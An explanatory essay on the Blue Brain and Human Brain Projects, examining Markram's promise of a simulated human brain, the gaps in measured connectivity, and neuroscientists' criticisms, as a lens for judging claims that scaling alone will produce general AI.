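# What Large Brain-Simulation Projects Teach About Judging Ambitious AI Capability Claims

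## The brain-simulation projects and the AI claim they are compared with

The Blue Brain Project (2005 to 2024) and the Human Brain Project (2013 to 2023) were European research programmes that built computer models of brain tissue and gathered data for them. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), founded the first and led the bid for the second. In 2009 he said publicly that a supercomputer could hold a model of the human brain within about ten years. Neither project produced one. People now compare that episode with the claim that more computing power and data will by themselves produce artificial general intelligence.

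### Neurons, columns and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and, when the input is strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse (a spike) along a fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, where it passes the signal to other neurons. Each synapse can push the receiving cell towards firing or hold it back, strongly or weakly. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* (Fan and Markram, 2019) puts the human brain at about 86 billion neurons and nearly as many other cells. Synapses are far more numerous. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or more than four thousand synapses per neuron.

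The cortex is the outer sheet of the brain, and in mammals most of it is neocortex. A 2005 announcement by IBM and EPFL, carried by SpaceDaily as *IBM And EPFL Join Forces To Uncover The Secrets Of Cognitive Intelligence*, put the neocortex at about 85% of the human brain's mass and credited it with language, learning, memory and complex thought. Blue Brain treated the neocortex as a repetition of one small cylinder of tissue, the cortical column, and chose to model a rat's column first. The number of neurons in a column depends on where its edge is drawn. *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014) gives about 100,000, while *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* gives several tens of thousands for a cylinder about a millimetre in size. Neuroscientists were still arguing over the size and location of columns in 2008, three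 years after Blue Brain adopted the column as its unit.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. Biologists have complete ones for a millimetre-long worm, *C. elegans*, and for the adult fruit fly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest volume of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells by late 2025. Even a finished connectome would leave much unknown, because the electron microscope images used to make it carry little information about how strong each synapse is.

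Neither project could copy a human brain's wiring from a map, so Blue Brain inferred connections instead. In 2019, for example, its researchers combined two large datasets into rules for how neurons in the mouse neocortex connect, then used the rules to generate a plausible wiring for 10 million neurons with 88 billion synapses.

### What a brain simulation calculates

A brain simulation is a computer model that calculates the activity of many connected neurons over time. At each step, a fraction of a millisecond long, it calculates the electrical state of every neuron, finds the ones that fire, and passes their signals through the model's synapses, which changes the state of the neurons that receive them.

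Models differ in how much of the cell they keep. A simplified model treats the neuron as a single point with one voltage, V. In the most common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the voltage obeys

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t)

where I is the current arriving through the synapses, R is the cell's resistance, V_rest is its resting voltage, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. A detailed model divides the neuron's branches into many short compartments, gives each its own voltage, and tracks the ion channels, pores in the cell's membrane that open and close to let charge through. *The scientific case for brain simulations* (2019) places Markram's best-known model, from 2015, in this detailed class.

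Population models are coarser. They use one unit for the average activity of a small patch of brain instead of simulating individual cells. The computational neuroscientist Alain Destexhe (2021) points out in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* that some whole-brain models of this type run on a laptop.

Nobody yet knows how much detail a faithful model needs. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a 230,000-neuron model of the mouse's primary visual cortex that researchers built in two versions, one with about 50,000 detailed neurons among simpler ones and one with only point neurons. The two versions gave consistent results. Blue Brain also worked with the Hebrew University of Jerusalem on a tool, released in 2020, that simplifies detailed neuron models while preserving their response to input. These results suggest that simple neuron models are adequate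 for some questions about electrical activity, but they don't show whether such models are adequate for studying learning or the effects of drugs that act on particular ion channels.

The choice also determines how much computing a simulation needs. For a whole mouse brain, with each neuron modeled as one to five compartments, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about 100 trillion operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single advanced graphics chip of 2025 is fast enough but has at most 288 gigabytes of memory. Research groups have run simulations close to the size of a human brain on large clusters of such chips, but with heavily simplified biology. A simulation's size is therefore weak evidence that it resembles a brain. Measurements are scarcer than computing power, especially recordings of activity and maps of wiring from the same animal.

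Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs by whatever means, and an emulation if it matches them by reproducing the internal causes. Most writers on the two projects use "simulation" for both. Fan and Markram wanted something close to emulation, a "digital copy" of the brain rather than a model that imitates some of its functions. Their method is usually called bottom-up simulation, which means building from measured cells and connections and expecting higher functions to appear without anyone designing them in. The copy was never of one particular brain. Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes the project's models as capturing average information about mouse tissue.

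### Two projects, one founder

Blue Brain, a Swiss project directed by Markram, began as a partnership between EPFL and IBM, which provided a BlueGene supercomputer. The Swiss federal government funded it, at 20 million francs a year from 2011 according to Technology Networks' *Simulating the Brain*. The project was announced in 2005 as a plan to model a column first and "eventually the whole brain", but its later goal was a detailed reconstruction and simulation of the mouse brain.

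The Human Brain Project was a much larger and looser body. It belonged to a new class of European programme, the Flagship. The European Commission's *FET Flagships* (2014) defines a Flagship as a research initiative of about ten years and about 100 million euros a year. The Commission would pay for half, the core project, and expected national governments and private funders to pay for the other half through partnering projects run by outside groups. CORDIS's *Flagships of Science*, the Commission's notice of the results, names the Human Brain Project and Graphene, a materials programme, as the two winners from six finalists.

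The Human Brain Project had received 607 million euros by its end, less than the promised billion, and 406 million of that came from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (reprinted from *Nature*). The Commission's expert panel, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), describes the whole 607 million as EU funding in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, but the Human Brain Project's *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023) notes that the figure includes contributions from partners. According to the project's closing statement, in Healthcare in Europe's *The Human Brain Project* (2023), the project involved 155 institutions in 19 countries.

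Newspapers conflated the Human Brain Project with Blue Brain from the start. The day before the official announcement, Cookson's *Human brain and graphene projects win funding* (*Financial Times*, 2013) described the new project as "an extension" of Blue Brain. Destexhe, a founding member of the Human Brain Project, wrote his commentary to correct that impression, which he thought a documentary film about Markram had repeated. He estimates that detailed simulation of the human brain took perhaps 10% of the project's budget and effort. The rest went to areas such as brain atlases, databases, medical informatics, robotics, and neuromorphic computers, whose circuits work somewhat like neurons.

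Destexhe also traces the Human Brain Project to Markram's group and its collaborators, and to a series of European projects that included FACETS and BrainScaleS. Members of those European projects extracted principles from experiments, turned them into equations and built those into hardware. The physicist Karlheinz Meier, who coordinated that work, became a co-director of the Human Brain Project alongside Markram and the neurologist Richard Frackowiak. Frégnac and Laurent, who were far more critical of the project, also describe it as a blend of these two traditions. Destexhe still gives Markram full credit as the initiator and doubts that the project could have existed without him.

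His account of the budget is persuasive, though the 10% is an insider's rough figure. He is less convincing when he blames the confusion on the press and on critics who had not read the plan. The Commission wrote in 2014 that the Human Brain Project aimed at "a realistic computer model of the brain by 2023". Blue Brain's record of the 2010 bid lists reconstructing and simulating the whole human brain as a key objective, and the original grant proposal, which Pipa and colleagues quote, expressed the hope "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Simulation was a small part of the spending but a large part of what was promised, so the verdict on the project depends on whether it is judged by its budget or its announcements.

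The Human Brain Project and Blue Brain separated in 2015. Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that the Human Brain Project's board voted that February to dissolve its three-man executive committee after a public dispute with neuroscientists. Markram lost his leading role. The Human Brain Project later dropped the idea of simulating the human brain cell by cell and turned to EBRAINS, an online infrastructure of brain data, atlases and simulation tools. Blue Brain continued to simulate cells in detail under Markram.

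Most of the dates below come from the Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements* and from Frégnac and Laurent. The source for the ten-year promise is *The Beauty and the Beast* (Bernard, 2021), an editorial on the same film.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | EPFL and IBM sign the agreement that launches Blue Brain | Blue Brain Project |
| November 2007 | Blue Brain announces a first model of a rat cortical column | Blue Brain Project |
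| July 2009 | Markram presents his ten-year goal in a public talk | Bernard |
| July 2010 | The Commission opens the Flagship contest; Markram's consortium applies in December | Blue Brain Project |
| 28 January 2013 | The Commission names the Human Brain Project and Graphene as winners | CORDIS |
| October 2013 | The Human Brain Project starts, with Markram as coordinator | Frégnac and Laurent |
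| July 2014 | Neuroscientists send the Commission an open letter of protest | Frégnac and Laurent |
| 26 February 2015 | The project's board votes to dissolve the executive committee | Physics Today |
| October 2015 | Blue Brain publishes its reconstruction of a small block of young rat cortex | Blue Brain Project |
| 30 September 2023 | The Human Brain Project ends | Healthcare in Europe |
| End of 2024 | Blue Brain ends | Blue Brain Project |

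### The scaling-alone claim

The scaling-alone claim is that more computation, more data and larger models are enough, without new ideas, to produce general intelligence, the ability to do most of the intellectual work people can do. Its main support comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, the amount of its training data or the computation used to train it.

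Markram extrapolated from the growth of supercomputers to a working human brain, and the scaling-alone claim similarly extrapolates from the growth of AI training to a general intellect. Both arguments also need an assumption that more computation does not justify. Brain modellers must assume that perception and thought will emerge once enough cells are simulated, and AI forecasters must assume that ever better prediction will turn into general ability.

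The methods, however, work in opposite directions. Blue Brain started with cells and hoped to produce behaviour, while AI developers start with behaviour, mostly text, and don't need a model's internal workings to resemble a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. It might reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, because it has learned from the brain's output and holds no copy of the brain. AI developers can also test at every size whether a model has become better at a task, whereas the builders of a cortical column can only compare its electrical activity with recordings from animals.

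In 2023 Frégnac, a neuroscientist who worked within the Human Brain Project and criticised it, used AI's past as a warning to his own field. He told *Nature* that unless Europe honestly evaluated its Flagship, neuroscience risked "the equivalent of the AI winter", one of the periods when funders abandoned AI research after its promises had failed. His warning was about funding and credibility, and it has no bearing on whether scaling works. The likeness between brain simulation and AI scaling is a hypothesis still to be tested. It would gain support if the claim that more computation leads to general ability turned out to rest on as little measurement as the claim that more neurons lead to a mind. It would lose support if AI models kept acquiring the predicted abilities as they grew.

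## How the promise of a simulated human brain was reasoned out

Because nobody could measure a whole brain, Markram proposed to measure a small piece of a rat's, work out the rules by which its cells connect, and have a supercomputer apply those rules to larger and larger volumes, up to a whole human brain. In the best-known version of this argument, his 2009 TED talk *A brain in a supercomputer*, he said his team had a proof of concept from a small part of the rodent brain and was scaling it up to the human one. "We can do it within 10 years," he said.

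Scientific American's 2015 article *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* put this promise at 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Markram used neither number in his TED talk, although TED's written introduction gives the synapse count. He said that his model of a cortical column had 10,000 neurons and 10 million synapses, and that the human neocortex had about a million such columns. That makes about 10 billion neurons, so even a perfect copy of every column would leave out most of the brain's 86 billion.

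He also thought computing power was in short supply. He said a handful of equations would describe the activity of the neocortex, "but what you do need is a very big computer."

### From recorded cells to a working column

The full method appeared in print only in October 2015, six years after the talk. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015) recorded the electrical behaviour of more than 14,000 neurons through fine glass pipettes and stained the cells to show their shapes. The neurons were in brain slices from two-week-old rats, all from an area of cortex that handles touch. The stain was clear enough for an expert to classify the shapes of 2,052 cells, and the team traced 1,009 of those in 3D digital form. In 2009 Markram had spoken of digital models of tens of thousands of neurons. The larger figure may include variants that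 a program generated from traced cells, but he didn't explain it.

The rest of the argument depends on those thousand cells being a fair sample of the tissue. That is a reasonable working assumption for one patch of cortex in rats of one age, but a much bolder one for other brain regions, ages or species.

Next the team sorted the cells into 55 types by shape and 11 by electrical behaviour, which gave 207 combinations. Sorting lets a small sample represent many cells, because a program can take one traced cell, vary its branches at random and produce many plausible variants. The finished model had about 31,000 neurons, so each traced cell stood in for about thirty. This works if the differences between cells of the same type don't matter much to the circuit.

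Markram and colleagues acknowledged that their sorting was provisional. They wrote that neuroscientists had no agreed objective classification of neurons. They left out genes and long-range connections because they had too little data, and in some cases they avoided finer divisions because each type would have had too few examples. For three rare types they had no tracings, so they used cells of the same shape from neighbouring layers. They omitted two more types because the stains were too poor. The count of 55 types therefore partly reflects how many cells the laboratory had managed to stain.

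The argument depended most on its third step, the wiring. In *Scientific American*, Markram (2012) addressed the objection that nobody can measure the connections among 100 trillion synapses. He wrote that the critics "are correct that we cannot measure the web of connections," and that his team therefore did not intend to measure all of it. Every fetus, he argued, builds a brain by following rules. Genes determine the types of cell, and an underlying plan determines where they go and how they connect. He argued that finding these rules is far easier than mapping everything they produce. Similarly, *An algorithm to predict the connectome of neural microcircuits* (Reimann et al., 2015) called mapping every synapse in the brain a "technically insurmountable challenge" and offered a way to predict synapses instead.

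In outline, to wire the simulated tissue, the program places the 31,000 neurons in a virtual block of 0.29 cubic millimetres, layer by layer, at densities measured in experiments. It then finds every point where one cell's output fibre (axon) passes close to another cell's input branches (dendrites), since a synapse could form there. It keeps only as many of these contacts as match two measurements from real tissue, the density of synapses along an axon and the number of synapses joining a connected pair. The result was about 8 million connections with 37 million synapses, none of which anyone had observed under a microscope.

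The method assumes that a neuron's shape and position are enough to determine which neurons it connects to. Blue Brain's own researchers later tested this assumption for the same kind of tissue that had inspired it. They reported in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (2024) that shape and position reproduced the targets of one class of inhibitory neuron, but that two other classes needed additional rules.

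Frégnac (2021), in *How Blue is the Sky?*, called the reasoning a kind of "bootstrap" logic, in which the modellers generate many plausible wirings, treat the simulations as if they were observations, and expect to gain knowledge from them.

The fourth step was to run the model. Markram described how, in 2008, his team gave the virtual column a simulated electrical pulse. Spikes spread between the layers and oscillated much as they do in living slices, and the activity continued after the pulse ended. He stressed that nobody had programmed this behavior. The 2015 work provided better evidence, because Markram and colleagues checked the model against many datasets not used to build it. The simulations reproduced a range of earlier experiments in slices and live animals without parameter tuning. This was a real success for the method, though the simulated tissue was the size of a grain of sand.

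Markram expected much more than realistic electrical activity. The Bend Bulletin's *Bringing a virtual brain to life* quotes him as reasoning, "If I build in enough biological detail, it would behave like a real brain." The column's tests covered only electrical activity, so they have no bearing on that claim. Frégnac notes that much simpler models had already produced similar spontaneous waves, so the waves aren't evidence that the extra detail mattered.

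The Human Brain Project consortium proposed a harder test in October 2010. It planned to connect its models to robots and compare their memory, behaviour and intelligence with those of animals and people. It also wrote that the first sign of a detailed model supporting even the simplest behaviour, such as getting round obstacles or remembering the place of a reward, "would be a major breakthrough." So in 2010 there was no example, even at the level of a mouse, to support the expectation that behaviour would emerge from detail.

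### From a column to a human brain

The last step was to scale up from animal brains to the human brain. The 2010 proposal listed a series of species, "rat, mouse, cat, monkey and ultimately humans," with the modellers transferring principles from each to the next. By 2012 Markram had shortened the series. He wrote that ethics limits experiments on people, but that all mammalian brains follow common rules with variations between species, so researchers could use a rodent model as a template and add human detail.

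That requires the common rules to matter more than the variations, but in 2009 Markram himself told the TED audience that the brain's wiring pattern was probably specific to each species, and that this might be why people cannot communicate with other animals.

His 2012 article gave dates for the enlargement in a chart titled "More Computer = More Brain." The neuron counts in the last column below come from multiplying the sizes on the chart.

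| Year | Model | Size on the chart | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Single neuron | 1 neuron | 1 |
| 2008 | Column of neocortex | 10,000 neurons | 10 thousand |
| 2011 | Group of columns | 100 columns | 1 million |
| 2014 | Complete rodent brain | 100 such groups | 100 million |
| 2023 | Complete human brain | 1,000 rodent brains | 100 billion |

The chart was not a reckless forecast of computing. It allows three years for each hundredfold increase from 2008 to 2014, then slows to nine years for the final thousandfold increase. The dates of its first three entries had already passed when Markram published it.

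The rows describe different kinds of step, though. Going from one column to a hundred mostly means running more copies of an existing model. Going from a hundred columns to a rodent brain means simulating regions that nobody had yet worked out how to model, and going on to a human brain means doing that again in a species whose living neurons researchers can rarely access. When the Blue Brain Project closed, its *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones* listed a digital copy of the mouse brain and an "initial draft of a part of the human brain."

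The promised date also moved. Ten years from the TED talk was 2019, but according to insideHPC's *Digital Brain by 2023?* (2011), Markram told a supercomputing conference in Hamburg in June 2011 that a simulation down to the level of cells might be possible by 2023. The text of the 2012 article says that scientists could be running the first human simulations by the end of the decade, roughly the original date, while its chart puts the complete brain in 2023. Frégnac thinks the round figure of ten years was useful in itself because it assured funders that they would live to see the result.

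### What the computing would take

Markram had long planned around what computers could do. He recalled in Boston University's *Mind over matter* in 2006 that he had first gone to IBM about five years earlier, "but it was too early," and went back when the company had a machine with enough processors.

Supercomputer speeds are measured in petaflops (a thousand trillion operations per second) and exaflops (a thousand petaflops). In the 2012 article, Markram wrote that petaflop machines could simulate a rat brain of 200 million neurons in cellular detail. He put the human brain at 89 billion neurons, about 445 times as many. If each neuron takes the same computing power, simulating a human brain needs at least 0.45 exaflops, so Markram asked for an exascale machine, one that reaches an exaflop. He conceded that even this machine could not simulate the brain at the level of molecules, although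 the 2010 proposal had aimed to solve the technological problems of simulating it "down to the molecular level."

Computer builders could turn such a figure into a schedule. insideHPC's *How the Human Brain Project will Push Supercomputing* (2014) relayed one from Bernd Mohr, who wrote about the project's main computer at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. An intermediate machine of about 50 petaflops would come in 2016 to 2018, and suppliers' plans suggested that exascale machines able to simulate the full brain would follow in about 2021 or 2022. In TOP500's *The Human Brain Project Will Push the Boundaries of Supercomputing*, Mohr argued that exascale computers would arrive with or without the project, but probably wouldn't suit brain simulation without further development, including much more memory.

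Anyone can estimate the memory. A simulation has to store something for every synapse. Suppose that is 10 bytes: five to say which of 86 billion neurons receives the signal (a label that long needs 37 binary digits), four for the strength of the connection, and one for the delay before the signal arrives. Then

100 trillion synapses × 10 bytes = 10¹⁴ × 10 bytes = 10¹⁵ bytes = 1 petabyte

or a million gigabytes. This is a minimum. Blue Brain's model gives each synapse at least four numbers of its own (its strength, its chance of releasing a signal, and two recovery times), and the branching neurons need memory as well. The number of synapses is also uncertain. In Hamburg Markram spoke of a thousand trillion, ten times the usual figure, which would raise the minimum to 10 petabytes. Pharmaceutical Intelligence's *European Researchers Model the Human Brain* (2015) puts the need at hundreds of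 petabytes, or a thousand bytes and more per synapse. That text promotes Cray supercomputers, so the figure deserves some caution.

These estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, but each is a number of items multiplied by the computing resources needed per item. An engineer who distrusted the low figure could plan for the high one, look up what manufacturers expected to sell, and estimate when a large enough machine would exist and what it would cost.

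### What nobody had measured

Nobody could do that calculation for the biology. Ramaswamy, Courcol and colleagues (2015), in *The neocortical microcircuit collaboration portal*, a companion to the main 2015 paper, counted the kinds of connection in the model. With 55 types of neuron there are 55 × 55 = 3,025 possible kinds, because a connection from type A to type B differs from one from B to A. In the virtual block, the neurons' branches came close enough to touch in 1,941 of these kinds. Experimenters had characterised only about 1% of the 1,941, or about 20, and the algorithm supplied the other 1,900 or so.

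Ramaswamy and colleagues also noted that measurements of how signals travel through a neuron's dendrites existed for only a small subset of the 207 combined types, and the model predicted the rest, as it did for connections.

Inference on that scale can be legitimate. Scientists often work from a few measured cases to many unmeasured ones, and Markram and colleagues argued that their result showed how to build a dense map of a circuit from sparse data without measuring "every conceivable biological parameter." They hoped the work would identify the minimum that experimenters must collect, which they called strategic data. If the rules are right, a computer can fill in the missing measurements with very little extra work.

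Only new measurements can show whether the rules are right. For roughly 99% of the kinds of connection, the researchers had no direct measurement to check their prediction against. The activity of the whole block matched experiments well, but many different wirings might produce similar activity, so a wrong prediction about one kind of connection could go unnoticed until somebody recorded from those cells.

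As the model grows, the number of unknowns grows faster than the number of neurons. Adding a second brain region with 55 cell types of its own would bring the total to 110 types and quadruple the possible kinds of connection to 12,100. A hundred such regions would give 5,500 types and about 30 million possible kinds. These figures only illustrate the growth, because real regions share many types and most distant cells never connect. Calculating the true total would require knowing how many types the human brain has and which of them connect, which was much of what the project hoped to find out.

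The main weakness of the ten-year promise is that Markram's plan based its dates on the computing requirements and assumed the biological measurements would be ready in time. Planners could derive a date from the memory estimate even if it was wrong by a factor of a hundred. But there was no list of the experiments needed for the biology, so they could not derive a budget or timetable for that work.

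### The public promise and the grant

The written commitments were more careful. According to the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, the consortium's summary of its goal in 2012, when it was competing for the Commission's funding, was to "lay the technical foundations for a new model of ICT-based brain research." ICT stands for information and communication technology. The grant description on CORDIS goes a little further and repeats the proposal's hope of "ultimately" emulating the brain's abilities. For the opening phase, however, it commits the project mainly to first versions of six ICT platforms, covering neuroinformatics (the organisation of brain data), brain simulation, high-performance computing, medical informatics, neuromorphic computing and neurorobotics.

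Either the simulated brain or the infrastructure could be taken as the Human Brain Project's goal, because the plan combined them. The project's framework agreement describes "a tightly integrated network of six ICT platforms" that would provide, among other things, "high-fidelity reconstructions of the mouse and human brains." This could be read as a plan for shared software and data that included some brain models, or as a plan for a model human brain with the necessary software around it. Markram's description of the project encouraged the second reading while leaving room for the first. In 2012 he called the virtual brain a scientific instrument on which researchers would book time, as astronomers do on a large telescope, which would make the brain itself a piece of infrastructure.

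The project's emphasis had begun to shift towards infrastructure before the award. Frégnac writes that Markram and Karlheinz Meier strengthened the computing side in the last stage of the Flagship contest, partly because the contest had a strong ICT focus. In their 2024 assessment, Pipa and colleagues described the project's specific objective as "developing a federated ICT infrastructure," and by that description the project did what it set out to do.

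The two goals also differed in whether anyone could hold the project to them. Daniel Pasini, a Commission official, told the Society for Neuroscience's *Q&A* (2014) that the first major milestone was a version of all six platforms, ready for internal testing within 18 months and for outside scientists within 30. Reviewers could check whether that software arrived on time. The grant description gave no date for emulating the brain's abilities beyond "ultimately," although the public had heard it would take ten years.

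## What neuroscientists objected to, and the replies

Frégnac and Laurent joined the Human Brain Project despite doubting some of the promises used to promote it. By 2014 they were criticising it in *Nature*, where they wrote that large simulations make little sense unless they are constrained by data and used to test precise hypotheses. They thought the project met neither condition. Other neuroscientists objected to averaging measurements from many cells, to the idea that a faithful copy of the brain would explain it, and to the lack of an agreed test of success. Many also complained about the project's management, but the scientific objections would apply under any management.

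### The missing connectome

In a book excerpt that Scientific American published as *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung objected to how Markram's Blue Brain simulation connected its neurons. He credited Markram with making the individual neurons realistic, each with hundreds of interacting electrical compartments. But nobody had a connectome of the cortex, so Markram relied on Peters' Rule, which holds that wiring is largely accidental and that a synapse forms with a certain probability wherever one cell's axon touches another's dendrite. Researchers had already found violations of the rule, and Seung expected many more. He argued that if the wiring was wrong, the simulation would be wrong too.

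Markram answered that general rules could replace the missing map. The algorithm his team published in 2015 was stricter than the coin toss Seung described, because its synapses had to match measurements from real tissue. But Seung's prediction also held up, because Blue Brain's own researchers later found two classes of inhibitory neuron that needed additional rules.

Blue Brain had models of neurons but no connectome, and Seung conceded that Markram could add real wiring data when it became available. He also pointed out that a connectome would not have been enough. Biologists have long had one for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about three hundred neurons, yet when Seung wrote, modellers had simulated only small parts of its nervous system. They had no good models of the worm's neurons, most of which don't spike, and the connectome didn't show which synapses excite and which inhibit.

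Gerstner, Sprekeler and Deco (2012) similarly wrote that researchers could simulate all or much of the brain from known components "if the relevant parameters were known". The objection is therefore more about timing than principle. Researchers have since built simulations directly on connectomes, such as the fruit fly's, but in 2009 Markram promised a simulated human brain in ten years without a map of any mammal's cortex.

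### Simulations with nothing to test

Frégnac and Laurent also complained that nobody had formulated biological hypotheses for the simulations to test. Modellers usually start with competing explanations, work out what each one predicts, and run an experiment to choose between them. In the spring of 2014 the project's directors announced plans to cut most of the experimental work and dissolve the cognitive-neuroscience programme. The biology that remained was mainly human brain imaging and atlases, which catalogue features such as cell types and gene expression without testing what they do. Frégnac and Laurent thought a massive database without "corrective loops between hypotheses and experimental tests" was at best a waste of time and money.

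Markram replied that other people would supply the hypotheses. In a 2011 interview with *Science* that Frégnac quotes, he said his team was "building a facility to build brain models," not just a model. He said the result would be "far more boring" than the public hoped, and that scientists would use it to test their own ideas. Frégnac also quotes him as saying in 2020 that even a complete failure would be informative, because it would prove that everything the modellers had put in "was not enough."

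The reply about the facility is partly reasonable, since astronomers don't need a single hypothesis to justify a telescope. But a telescope collects new observations, while a simulation can only work out the consequences of its builders' assumptions. Frégnac describes a related difficulty in showing that a pattern of activity means something. A researcher has to know how often the pattern would occur by chance, which is hard to define when the researcher can also generate unlimited simulated data and treat it as observation.

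The argument that failure would be informative is weaker. A model with hundreds of estimated components might fail because something is missing or because one of the estimates is wrong, and researchers could not tell which from the failure alone.

A simulation could succeed and still be uninformative. Jirsa, who leads part of the Human Brain Project, defends both projects in *Say What Was Not Said* (2021), but he calls the waves of activity in Blue Brain's simulated tissue "far from surprising". He writes that most theorists can predict the waves, including their speed and shape, with paper and pencil from the architecture of the network.

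### Averaging and the 20 million circuits

The neuroscientist Eve Marder (2021), in *Charismatic and Visionary Leaders*, recalls hearing Markram present his plan at a conference in Barcelona in 2012. She found it beautiful but thought it could not work, partly because his group was collecting rich data from many neurons and then, as she understood the plan, building the model from the averages.

A cell built from the average of several cells can behave unlike any of them. Suppose a cell fires properly only if the strengths of two of its ion channels multiply to about 10. A cell with strengths of 1 and 10 works, as does one with 10 and 1. A cell with their average strengths, 5.5 and 5.5, fails because the product is about 30. In more realistic models, averaging the channel strengths of neurons that each fire one spike per burst has produced a neuron that fires three.

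How much this matters depends on how much working circuits differ. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied this variation in the pyloric circuit, which drives part of a lobster's stomach and is small enough to simulate exhaustively. Its neurons fire bursts in a fixed three-part sequence that repeats about every one and a half seconds, so it is easy to check whether a model of the circuit works.

They reduced the circuit to three model neurons, a pacemaker and two followers, connected by seven inhibitory synapses. For the neurons they chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of one follower (LP) and six of the other (PY), all with activity in the range of real cells recorded in isolation. For the synapses they chose strengths from zero up to 100 nanosiemens, a unit of electrical conductance, which is enough to take over the receiving cell's voltage almost completely. Four synapses had five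 possible strengths and the three onto PY had six. Trying every combination gave

(5 × 5 × 6) × (5⁴ × 6³) = 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits

and simulating them took several months on a cluster of computers.

Prinz and colleagues then found that the neurons fired in the right order in 4,047,375 circuits, or 20%. They compared each of these with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. They kept a circuit only if every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

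These successful circuits varied widely in their neurons and synapses. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, and it is also weak in real animals. Two of the circuits had almost identical rhythms even though every setting compared between them differed by at least a factor of three.

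The circuits still varied widely under stricter matching. Prinz and colleagues picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and found 534, 633 and 207 others, respectively, within 10% of each on all 15 features. Among these matches, most synapses covered their full range of strengths, but the speed of the rhythm depended largely on which pacemaker neuron the circuit had.

Prinz and colleagues called their models only semi-realistic. Each neuron was a single compartment, and the models left out two of the circuit's cell types. The team also noted that real circuits have to keep working while various chemicals alter their neurons, a requirement that might have eliminated many of the successful models. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether a database of models could show how animals actually build their circuits.

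It cannot do that alone, but there is also evidence from animals. Experimenters had measured severalfold differences in the ion channels of the same identifiable neuron in different individuals, and Marder's group later found considerable variation in how strongly such neurons express the genes for their channels. A more recent modelling study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, also found wide variation among circuits with the same type of rhythm. Seven of the circuits' 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range, although the sample was small.

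*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives a general reason why many different internal settings of a circuit must lead to the same output. The circuit has far more settings than its output has measurable features. Disturbing the circuit, for instance by injecting current into one neuron, can reveal differences that don't show in its normal activity.

It is very hard to fit a model of a whole brain to recordings, because many different settings can produce the same activity. In a model of a three-neuron lobster circuit, 452,516 versions matched the animals' rhythm, so the rhythm can't identify the right one. Larger models have far more unknowns. Blue Brain's 2015 model has 1,941 kinds of connection, and allowing just five strengths for each would give 5¹⁹⁴¹ possible settings, a number with 1,357 digits. Nobody can search them all, so a modeller who adjusts the settings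 until the activity looks right won't know how many other settings would also work.

The wrong solution might pass every test on normal activity and still respond differently from the real brain to a drug or an injury, which matters a great deal for a project that hoped to study disease. Jirsa accepts that real brains also differ in this way, since the same structural damage can devastate one person and have little effect on another.

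He argues, however, that it is "not a showstopper" for bottom-up models. He says modellers should look for the whole range of settings that work rather than a single best one, because that range may let a brain tolerate damage. The lobster experiment partly supports him. Prinz and colleagues concluded that it may not be necessary to fine-tune every synapse, provided the settings balance one another. It is also easier to find one of half a million working settings than a single correct one.

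But 98% of the combinations failed, so the modeller needs either measurements of many settings in the same animal or a known output to tune the model to. Marder wrote that in 2012 Markram planned no such tuning and expected realistic data to make the model work automatically, which struck her as "magical thinking".

Blue Brain's program gave its cells randomly varied branches, so it did not reduce them all to averages. Jirsa reports Frégnac's view that this would still not be enough. The differences between synapses may hold information such as memories, and random variation around a mean would erase that information.

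In fairness to Markram, Marder writes that nobody had a simple solution to the problem in 2012. She adds that the American BRAIN Initiative and the Allen Institute, a large private research centre, have faced the same difficulty with their own big datasets.

### Copying the brain and explaining it

Many critics doubted that running a simulated brain would explain how the brain works, even if the wiring and cells were all correct. *Markram's Electric Gland* (2015), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, warned that Markram was in danger of simulating "a kind of electric gland", a thing that produces electrical activity and nothing else. Marder raised a related problem with the cortical column. A column in a living brain constantly exchanges signals with many other areas, but in a slice it is cut off from them, so she couldn't see what output anyone would measure to decide whether a model of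 it was working.

Neuroscientists also have not settled which details to copy. The neuroscientist Jim Olds told IEEE Spectrum (*The Cat Brain Cliff Notes*, 2009) that his field had no fundamental theory of cognition, comparable to relativity in physics, that would identify the basic unit to model. Markram thought the basic unit was the neuron, Olds said, but it might be the ion channel or the tiny spines on which synapses sit.

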